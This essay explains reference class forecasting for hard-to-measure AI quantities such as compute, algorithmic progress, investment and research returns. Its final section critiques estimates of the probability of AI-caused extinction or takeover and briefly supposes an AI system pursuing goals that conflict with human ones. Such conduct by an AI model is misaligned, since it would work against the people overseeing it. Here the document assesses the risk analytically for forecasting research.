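# Reference classes and analogies for estimating AI quantities that are hard to measure

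## What is estimated by comparison, and how it is done

Reference class forecasting estimates an unknown quantity from the outcomes of similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out its logic in the 1970s, as a remedy for plans that run late and over budget. People who forecast artificial intelligence use it, along with looser comparisons to brains, chess programs, railways and government programmes, because nobody can directly measure several of the numbers they need most.

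### Quantities that resist measurement

Compute, the computing work that goes into an AI system, is the easiest of these quantities to define. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP needed to train its final version. The research institute Epoch AI tracks these figures, and its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains how to calculate them either from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Developers often do not report training compute plainly, so even for existing models the figure tends to be an estimate.

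The compute needed for human-level performance can't be counted from a training run, because no system yet does the whole range of human work. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, cites two figures that forecasters have used instead. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that a human performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first thirty years of life. Tom Davidson's median estimate in 2023 for training a system with general human-level ability was 10³⁶ FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹².

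The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance also falls over time as methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. If a new model uses ten times the FLOP of an old one, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed to a third, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

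However, effective compute has a value only relative to a chosen measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. Algorithmic gains also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for small models trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP. It also attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to one change of architecture, from the LSTM (an older kind of network) to the transformer. A forecast that uses one smooth multiplier, as *GATE* does, leaves all of this out, and Epoch AI lists the simplification among the model's limitations.

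Capability is hard to measure because models outgrow the tests. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), describes how models quickly saturated benchmarks built on school and professional exams, and then did much the same with expert-level ones. Once models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, the score gives only a lower bound on their ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon has no maximum, but measuring it still requires tasks long enough for models to fail at, and METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning. Anyone who wants to know the horizon in other work, or in three years, has to estimate it by other means.

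AI spending is hard to measure, even though money leaves records, because companies do not report it separately. Soto and colleagues note that the national accounts have no line for it. The capital expenditure of the big cloud companies can overstate AI spending because it includes everything else they build. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property, plant and equipment. Headline capital expenditure can also understate AI spending, because it can miss data centres that a company rents.

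Epoch AI estimates American AI investment by subtraction. It projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP, attributes any purchases above that trend to AI, and adds data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the total for data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. If companies have cut their ordinary computer purchases to pay for AI ones, the subtraction gives too low a figure. These estimates cover only money already spent, and the ceiling on future spending does not appear in any accounts.

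The returns to research, written r, are also estimated by comparison. They are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling all the research done so far doubles the software's efficiency if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2. Neither the input nor the output can be measured directly. To estimate the input, Epoch AI's modellers started from about 20,000 authors of machine-learning papers in 2019, assumed there were 50,000 researchers at $100,000 a year each, and got $5 billion a year, give or take a factor of five. They based their estimate of r on other software, such as computer chess and computer vision, for which an earlier study had found values of around 1.25.

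### The inside and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the singular information includes its author, style and plot, and the distributional information is how novels sell. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. In planning, this leads to optimism. A building finishes on time only if the deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

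Their remedy was to stop listing the ways a plan could fail and to ask how long such projects usually last. They called this the external approach, as against the internal one. The names that stuck are the outside view, which forecasts from the outcomes of similar cases, and the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case itself. (People now use the pair for other contrasts as well, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records, for instance one's own reasoning against the opinions of others.)

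In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the distinction between the inside and outside views. He had assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools, and after a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take. The guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable groups had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he made his own guess but had not connected it to their project. The book took eight more years and was never used. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke that should not count as evidence. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer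 lies.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, condensed the procedure into three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past cases, broad enough for its statistics to mean something and narrow enough for its members to be comparable with the target.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the target in the distribution.

Most of the quarrels concern the first step, since any case belongs to many classes at once.

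The 1977 version had five steps, because Kahneman and Tversky did not want to throw the expert's own impression away. After the class and its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and pulls the estimate toward the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category average 4,000, and the expert believes he could correctly rank pairs of manuscripts by future sales 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a crude estimate of ρ. The corrected forecast is 0.6 of the way from the category average to the expert's estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, the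 forecast would be the category average. The gain in precision is smaller than most people would guess. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some questions come with almost no distributional information. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia, and most questions about future AI resemble these. For hard cases, they suggested comparing a different quantity. Projects in different technologies may have incomparable costs but comparable percentage overruns, because overruns reflect how realistically people plan. They also warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

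### Classes, analogies, anchors and trends

Forecasters use "comparison" for several methods backed by different amounts of evidence, and *GATE* contains examples of each. To estimate how fast the stock of AI chips can grow, Epoch AI's modellers used a study of 635 chip factories that companies began building between 1990 and 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to reach production, depending on the region. These factories are a reference class because their build times form a distribution, from which a forecaster can calculate how often a given build time occurred.

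One estimate of the returns to research used data from Stockfish, a chess program, for one of the parameters that determine those returns, because the Stockfish data were by far the best available. This is an analogy, which is a comparison with one or a few cases based on shared features. We can't tell from a single program how often software research behaves the same way, so the strength of the argument depends on how closely improving a chess engine resembles improving a language model.

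An anchor is a known quantity from another domain that a forecaster uses as the starting value for an unknown one. An example is Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty years of human life. Psychologists use "anchoring" for a bias in which any starting number pulls later judgments toward it, and forecasters who choose an anchor deliberately are exposed to that bias too. Trend extrapolation instead extends the quantity's own past path, assuming that whatever drove it will continue to do so.

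The choice of comparison can affect an estimate far more than the arithmetic that follows. Epoch AI's modellers estimated in three ways how much more efficient AI software could ever become. Comparing the brain anchor with Davidson's estimate suggested room for twelve orders of magnitude. A theoretical argument about the smallest network that could learn a standard image collection suggested ten. Extrapolating the trend since 2014 suggested about four, which they thought more likely than not. They called the parameter highly speculative and let it range from a factor of 50 to a factor of 100 million.

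### A worked example

In an invented example, a company has budgeted $10 billion for a data centre and wants to estimate its final cost. Its analysts find ten past projects they consider similar and divide each project's final cost by its original budget. From lowest to highest, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.5.

The median ratio is 1.25, halfway between the fifth and sixth, so the median forecast is $12.5 billion. Two of the ten ratios, 2.1 and 3.5, imply a cost of $21 billion or more, which the analysts would report as a 20% chance. Only one project came in under budget. The average ratio is 1.52, which gives a forecast of $15.2 billion. This is well above the median because one project cost 3.5 times its budget. Without that project, the average forecast drops to $13 billion, but the median drops only to $12 billion.

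This calculation uses the ten projects to estimate how far such budgets go wrong. It leaves out chip prices, power lines and the contractor, which belong to the inside view and which the $10 billion budget presumably already took into account. Ten cases are too few to reliably distinguish a 20% chance of a severe overrun from a 10% or 30% chance.

### Calibration and logarithms

One data centre is not enough to tell whether a 20% chance was a good forecast. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen or ranges contain the true value. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven of them happen, the forecasts were well calibrated; if only four happen, they were overconfident. Similarly, nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the true value.

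People usually give ranges that are too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people are 98% sure of a range, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges missed about as often as their stated probabilities implied. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback, which forecasters don't get when they estimate the compute needed for human-level AI.

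Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, forecasting a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well forecasts make that distinction. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

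Quantities that span many orders of magnitude also need to be estimated in logarithms. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a compute requirement lies between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. The ordinary average of the two ends is 5 × 10³⁵, which is half the upper end, and the lower end has almost no effect on it. Spreading probability evenly over that range would put 90% of it above 10³⁵. In logarithms the ends are 24 and 36 and the midpoint is 30, and 10³⁰ is a factor of a million from either end. Logarithms also suit these estimates because people build them mostly by multiplying (operations per joule times joules per dollar, for example), so errors compound as factors and add up as logarithms. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line in logarithms, which makes it easy to convert an error in FLOP into an error in years. At the historical rate that Ho and colleagues found, algorithmic progress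 alone makes up for a tenfold error in a little over two years.

Budgets are an exception, because the total bill is a sum of dollars. Averaging the ten ratios from the invented example in logarithms gives about 1.40, or $14 billion per data centre, which implies $140 billion for ten. A company that built ten with exactly those overruns would pay $152 billion.

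## What makes a reference class a good one

The forecast in the invented example depended on the analysts' judgment that the ten projects were similar to their own project. Another team could pick a different ten and get a different answer with the same arithmetic. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Any single thing has countless attributes, so it belongs to countless classes, and an outcome may be common in some and rare in others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

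Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as frequency, and many consider it fatal to that definition. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it. For example, if probability is a degree of belief, the believer still has to decide which frequency the belief should follow. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the related argument that the hard question about a single case is which objective facts ought to constrain our beliefs, and that redefining probability doesn't answer it.

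### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The demand for reliability stops the narrowing before only the target remains. To test the rule, suppose the company with the $10 billion data centre wants to know the chance of going over budget by half or more. Its analysts collect these (invented) records:

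| Class | Past projects | Over budget by half or more |
|---|---|---|
| Construction projects above $5 billion | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Data centres of any size | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Data centres above $5 billion | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| The company's own data centres above $5 billion | 0 | none |

The narrowest class is empty. The class of data centres above $5 billion has three members, and a 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 1% to 91%, so few people would call that frequency reliable. That leaves the two classes with frequencies of 40% and 15%, and the analysts cannot use the rule to choose between them because neither class contains the other. They also cannot calculate the frequency for data centres above $5 billion from those two figures, which would be compatible with none of the three going over budget or with all of them. Reichenbach knew that overlapping classes caused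 this problem and advised collecting more cases in the overlap, which here means waiting for companies to build more of these data centres.

The rule also doesn't define "reliable". Analysts who choose a class of 60 projects over a class of three accept more error from unlike cases to reduce the error from having few cases, and they need some way to weigh the two. The rule is even less useful for estimating the compute that human-level performance requires, because the narrowest class, systems that do the whole range of human work, contains only people.

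### Exchangeability

A forecaster needs an assumption that links past cases to a new one. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) uses exchangeability, an idea it takes from Bruno de Finetti. Cases are exchangeable in some quantity if the joint probability of their values stays the same however we reorder the cases. Suppose a forecaster judges ten projects exchangeable in their overruns, then sees the ten overrun ratios without the project names. The forecaster has no reason to match the highest ratio with any particular project. A new project is exchangeable with the ten if this still holds for all eleven. If a new case is exchangeable with a large set of past cases, the forecaster can use an event's frequency in that set (its base rate) as its probability in the new case.

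Exchangeability has to be weaker than independence because, as the textbook chapter *Modelling* points out, past values carry no information about future ones if a forecaster's model treats a series of quantities as fully independent. Exchangeable cases are informative because they share an unknown frequency, which every past case helps to estimate.

Cases can also be exchangeable in one quantity but not in another. A $100 million data centre and a $10 billion one are not exchangeable in cost, but they may be in the ratio of cost to budget. Cases that follow a trend are not exchangeable, because their order matters. The compute used in each year's largest model has trended upward, so those amounts are not exchangeable, but the yearly growth rates might be if growth has been steady.

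Lindley and Novick used Simpson's paradox to show what goes wrong when people skip this judgment. In their example, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. Among the men, however, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recover, and among the women, 20% and 30% do. The treated group does better overall only because 30 of its 40 members are men, who recover more often with or without treatment. A new patient who is equally likely to be a man or a woman has a 40% chance of recovery with the treatment and a 50% chance without it.

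They then kept the numbers and changed the story. White and black varieties of a plant replace treatment and control, high yield replaces recovery, and tall and short plants replace men and women. The white variety does better overall but worse among tall plants and among short ones, and this time the grower should plant it. One explanation is that white plants tend to grow tall, so a new white seed probably will too. The new seed is therefore exchangeable in yield with past white plants, whereas the new patient is not exchangeable in recovery with past treated patients, because the doctor mostly gave the treatment to men. Since the two tables contain the same numbers, no rule that uses only the numbers can pick the right class in both cases.

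The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose developers have used a new training method mostly on their largest models, which would have scored well anyway. Someone choosing a method for a small model should then compare small models trained with the new method to small models trained without it. But if the method raises scores by making larger models affordable, comparing only models of equal size would hide its main benefit.

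### What one or two cases must share with the target

An analogy doesn't supply a frequency, so a forecaster has to judge the shared features directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits the basic vocabulary to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between the source (the familiar case) and the target. The negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that may or may not hold for the target, including the one the forecaster wants to infer.

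The philosopher Mary Hesse added that, in a good argument from analogy, the inferred feature must be causally connected to the known similarities, and the known differences must not include any essential feature of the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. Once they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

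For example, one estimate of the returns to research relied on the chess program Stockfish. The positive analogy includes how programmers improve both chess engines and language models, which is by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. The negative analogy includes the cost of a trial. Developers can test a change to Stockfish by having it play thousands of quick games, but testing a change to a large language model may take an expensive training run. The value of r is in the neutral analogy. The cost of trials plausibly affects how much progress a given research effort produces, so this difference weakens the argument from Stockfish to language models. The difference between playing chess and writing text matters only if it affects how quickly researchers run out of good ideas.

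Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to points, but his argument was still reasonable. Franklin could also propose an experiment to settle the question, which people forecasting AI a decade ahead usually can't.

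*Structure-Mapping* (1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, gave a different account of which similarities matter. It argued that an analogy carries over relations between things and discards their attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, whatever their shapes. Gentner's systematicity principle adds that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. When an atom is compared to the solar system, "more massive than" carries over from the sun and planets to the nucleus and electrons because it is tied to attraction and orbit, while "hotter than" is left out because it isn't. Gentner called a match of attributes without relations "mere appearance". A comparison of AI data centres with railways would be mere appearance if it rested on how much land and steel both use, but an analogy in her sense if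 it rested on companies borrowing to build capacity before the demand arrives.

A connected system of matches can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument for life on Mars based on the microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes. The argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely. Microbes live in Antarctica despite the cold, so sharing that cold makes the analogy more complete but life less likely. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore asks for an explicit account of how the shared features are connected to the inferred feature in the source (here, Antarctica). He then checks that the target (Mars) isn't missing anything critical to that connection.

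According to the encyclopedia, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. Many good analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, not how probable it is. So a single analogy can justify including a value in a forecast's range, but it can't determine how much weight that value should get.

Memory also affects which analogies forecasters consider. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote persuasive arguments about scenarios that had the same underlying structure as films they had seen. The share who used the film in their argument was 70% when the scenario also resembled it on the surface and 30% when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that match only in structure, but there is still reason to doubt the first comparison that comes to mind.

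### Between a narrow class and a broad one

When a narrow class has at least a few cases, a forecaster does not have to choose between it and a broader one. Partial pooling is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × narrow mean + (1 − w) × broad mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class and σ² is the variance among them, so σ²/n measures how far chance could have moved the narrow mean. The term τ² is the variance among the true means of all the narrow classes in the broad one. If those classes hardly differ, τ² is small and the estimate stays near the broad mean. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction, with w in place of ρ.

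Suppose, in another invented example, that forecasters want to know by what factor investment in a technology grows in the five years after its first commercial success. They work in powers of ten. Across all technologies the mean is 0.3, a factor of 2. Across computing technologies it is 0.9, a factor of about 8, but there are only two cases. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.16, σ²/n is 0.08 and w is 0.04/0.12, or 1/3. The estimate is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, a factor of about 3.2. If more computing cases turned up with the same mean, the estimate would move toward it:

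| Cases in the narrow class | w | Estimate (log₁₀) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 9/10 | 0.84 | 6.9 |

With two cases, and assuming normal distributions on a log scale, the 90% range for the next computing technology is still wide, from a factor of about 0.6 to about 16. Most of that width comes from σ², the ordinary variation between technologies, which more data would not remove.

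The formula's weak point is τ², which forecasters can estimate only by comparing several narrow classes. When they have few, they have to guess. In the two-case example, τ² = 0.01 would give a factor of 2.3, and τ² = 0.16 would give a factor of 5. The formula also assumes that the narrow classes are exchangeable. A forecaster who knows a specific reason why investment grows faster in computing than in other technologies should include it in the model, because pulling the estimate toward the general average would otherwise lose that information.

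People who make thousands of similar predictions, such as insurers, can check which weights work best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that scale helps for this reason. Purely statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions, but they can't solve it for an individual case, such as the compute needed for human-level AI.

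### Combining classes that disagree

Sometimes a forecaster wants to use two classes that overlap without either containing the other, as with the data centres and the $5 billion projects. The rule for combining them can then matter as much as the classes do. Suppose one class gives an event a probability of 1% and the other gives it 20%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 10.5%. An alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 1/99 and 1/4, so their geometric mean is the square root of 1/396, or about 1/19.9, which is a probability of about 4.8%.

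The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the classes applies and the forecaster can't tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, which gives an overall probability of 10.5%. The geometric mean of odds is more defensible if both figures are noisy estimates of the same underlying probability, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. With this method, updating both figures on new evidence and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first and then updating. The same is true of the arithmetic mean only if the forecaster also updates the weights on the two classes.

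The geometric mean is very sensitive to figures near zero. If the lower figure were one in a million instead of 1%, the combined probability would drop to about 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean would still be 10%. If the event has never happened in one class, that class's raw frequency is zero, and so is the geometric mean, whatever the other class's figure. A forecaster who uses the geometric mean therefore has to replace the zero with a small positive probability first, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen.

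Neither average can exceed its higher input, but the right estimate is sometimes higher than both. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and each of two features on its own raises it to 20%. If the features are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the odds by 2.25, so a case with both has a probability of 36%, while either average would give 20%.

The same choice arises with quantities, where a forecaster can average two point estimates or mix two distributions. Suppose one class suggests that a cost will double and another that it will grow eightfold, or about 0.3 and 0.9 in powers of ten, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the point estimates gives 0.6, a factor of 4. If the forecaster keeps the standard deviation of 0.1 around that average, the chance of a more than fivefold increase is about 16%. A half-and-half mixture of the two distributions has the same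 mean, but its probability sits in two humps around 2 and 8, with very little near 4. The chance of a more than fivefold increase is then about 49%. A company deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs the mixture, because the average hides the disagreement between the classes. (How forecasters should average biological anchors for AI compute is a dispute of this kind.)

### Checks on a class

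Four checks apply before any of this arithmetic.

1. **Shared causal mechanism.** Whatever produced the outcomes in the class should also operate in the target. Forecasters should be able to describe the mechanism and name a difference that would break it. If they know only that two features tend to go together, they need more cases than if they understand why.

2. **Same units.** The quantity has to mean the same thing in every case. Returns to research are not comparable if one study counts input in researchers and another in dollars, since wages rise over time. A time horizon at a 50% success rate is not comparable with one at 80%.

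3. **Complete sampling.** The class has to include the failures. A list of published textbooks, for example, would have left out the teams in Kahneman's story that never finished, and would have shown no risk of failure at all. The safest practice is to write down the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and then to include every case that meets it.

4. **Enough independent cases.** If 2 of 10 cases had some outcome, a 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 3% to 56%. With 20 of 100, it runs from about 13% to 29%. Both intervals assume independent cases, and ten data centres that all went over budget in the same chip shortage are closer to one observation than to ten. If every pair of cases has a correlation of c, then n cases are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones when estimating an average. At a correlation of 0.5, ten cases are worth 1.8,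 and a hundred are still worth slightly less than two.

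## How comparisons mislead, and the dispute over the outside view

A reference class that fails one of these checks still yields a base rate that looks like any other. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of reference classes for what might happen once AI surpasses human intelligence, and estimates how often something like extinction or a takeover of resources occurs in each. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and it contains examples of most of the ways a comparison can mislead.

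### How a comparison becomes spurious

Some cases share a label with the target but have different causes. Freitas-Groff's classes include defective products, such as recalled cars, and an AI system that killed people would be a defective product too. But a car recall usually starts with a faulty part, while the feared AI catastrophe involves a system pursuing goals that conflict with ours, so whatever makes recalls common or rare has little bearing on the risk of such a catastrophe. Recalls also become more common as a society cares more about safety, which is how Freitas-Groff explains the steady rise in the share of cars with reported defects.

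Other reference classes mislead because a case's outcome affected whether it was recorded. Freitas-Groff took past inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which rarely includes inventions that changed nothing, so it overstates the share that transformed the world. It also understates the risk of extinction, because an invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. The AI Incident Database includes only cases in which AI systems caused problems, so a forecaster has to choose what to divide by to get a rate. About 0.03% of AI companies since 1982 had a critical incident on record, compared with 11% of major AI companies.

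Mismatched units can change an estimate by many orders of magnitude. In the class of product defects, the highest figure is 58.5%, the share of car models recalled within 50 years of production. The lowest is about 2 in 10 billion, an estimate of the chance that contaminated or otherwise defective meat kills someone. The two differ by a factor of almost three billion, mostly because they measure different things. Mismatched units of time are harder to notice. Humans took thousands of years to drive other species extinct, so if AI moves at the pace of a biological species, its first ten years correspond to almost none of the human effect. When Freitas-Groff measured time in computations instead, ten years corresponded to about a quarter of the human effect on large animals. He gave the two measures of time equal weight.

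A class can also contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. Freitas-Groff recorded the share of large animal species (50%), large and medium-sized mammals (34%) and large animal genera (67%) that died out after humans arrived. He then divided each figure by the number of great apes and by the number of primates, because as far as he knew the other apes and primates had not caused extinctions. Together, the original and divided figures fill nine rows of his table, all based on the spread of humans. He reduced the weight on overlapping estimates, which keeps them from counting nine times, but they are still evidence from only one case.

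Sometimes a reference class is sound until the process behind it changes. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) quotes growth rates that the economist Robin Hanson compiled for all of human history. By Hanson's figures, the economies of farming societies doubled about every 860 years from 4700 BC. From around 1730, the economy began doubling every 58 years, and later about every 15. A forecaster in 1730 could have had more than six thousand years of data and still been wrong about the next doubling time by a factor of 15. Even a long record of one process is weak evidence about whether another is about to replace it.

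Finally, a forecaster who already knows what answer he wants can pick the class that gives it. Suppose ten classes all look defensible, and their base rates follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest of the ten will typically be about 35 times the median, and the lowest about 1/35 of it. Readers who see only the chosen class can't tell that the forecaster searched for it. When two people with opposing views do this, they play what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", each answering the other's class with a new one without settling the disagreement.

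### Reference classes for extinction

Freitas-Groff's study gives an idea of how much room there is for this game. He used six kinds of class:

- **New dominant species.** How many other species died out when humans arrived, or when people introduced invasive mammals to islands?
- **Known extinction threats.** How likely are asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and similar events to kill everyone?
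- **Past inventions.** How many inventions would have looked threatening at the time, given that none of them caused human extinction?
- **Product defects.** How often do cars, drugs and meat turn out to be dangerous?
- **AI systems so far.** If recorded incidents follow some statistical distribution, how often would one kill 8 billion people?
- **States and firms.** How much of the world's resources do organisations control? The idea is that an organisation is already more intelligent than any one person. This class gives no figure for extinction.

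These are his estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

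(One of these figures must be wrong, because a geometric mean can't exceed the highest value. The 0.10% appears to be the ten-year maximum, carried over by mistake.)

The figures for past inventions come from a simple formula. Freitas-Groff started from a standard prior for an unknown frequency, the Jeffreys prior, which is symmetric around 50%. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives

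chance of extinction from the next one = 1 / (2n + 2)

Since the number of extinctions is always zero, the estimate depends only on how many past inventions someone counts as threatening. He counted an invention if he could construct a story in which it caused extinction. His highest and lowest estimates correspond to about 7 and about 80 inventions, so most of the tenfold gap between them comes from different definitions of "threatening". He suggests treating the estimate as an upper bound, because it ignores everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

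For AI systems so far, he fitted several distributions to at most a few dozen incidents. The normal distribution put the chance of an incident killing 8 billion people at essentially zero, and the Pareto distribution, which allows for extreme events, put it at up to about 1 in 76,000. None of the distributions passed a test of fit.

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff started from equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely repeated each other, and occasionally made exceptions for classes he found especially convincing. He gave the most weight to the new species class, then to the known threats, and far less to the rest. Depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, the prior on human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The weighted arithmetic mean across the classes was about 4% and the weighted geometric mean was about 0.03%, so the choice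 of averaging rule alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 100, as expected when some of the inputs are close to zero.

The width of the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 comes from decisions about what to count, so the range is not a confidence interval, and collecting more data on car recalls wouldn't narrow it. The middle of the range isn't especially likely either, because nobody drew these classes at random from a population of relevant ones. Adding another plausible class could widen the range.

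The spread does help show where the disagreement lies. The arithmetic means for new species and known threats differ by a factor of about 1,200. Freitas-Groff suggests that AI may be more dangerous than the known threats because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something pursuing a goal. Anyone who accepts that will put little weight on comparisons with asteroids. But the argument rests on how AI systems would behave, and no frequency in the table supports it.

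Freitas-Groff also concludes that the classes give some reason to doubt a probability of extinction in the middle or high double digits. Only the extinction of large animals after humans arrived directly supports a probability that high, and dividing by the eight great ape species cuts that estimate from 50% to about 6%. (He discounts the 58.5% for car recalls because most recalled cars kill nobody.) This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, intelligence may be what made humans dangerous, in which case gorillas don't belong in the class and the division is a mistake. He also claims that the risk is too large to dismiss as a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but that also depends on giving weight to the species and invention classes.

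One of his observations is more useful than the averages because it suggests a mechanism. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had more time to adapt. The comparison involves only one invading species, and the continents differed in other ways. But if sudden arrival was the reason, the speed at which AI improves should matter for the risk.

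### A single precedent

People who argue about AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. They usually justify it by noting that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause a global catastrophe. They also note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology made of software and developed mostly by private companies, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

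A single precedent isn't enough to separate the causes of an outcome. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the causes were Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. According to another, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. These explanations imply different advice for an AI treaty, and we would need more attempts to find out which causes mattered most. One attempt is also too few to give a useful estimate of the success rate. Under the formula that Freitas-Groff applied to inventions, the next attempt after one failure has a 25% chance of success, with a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 85%.

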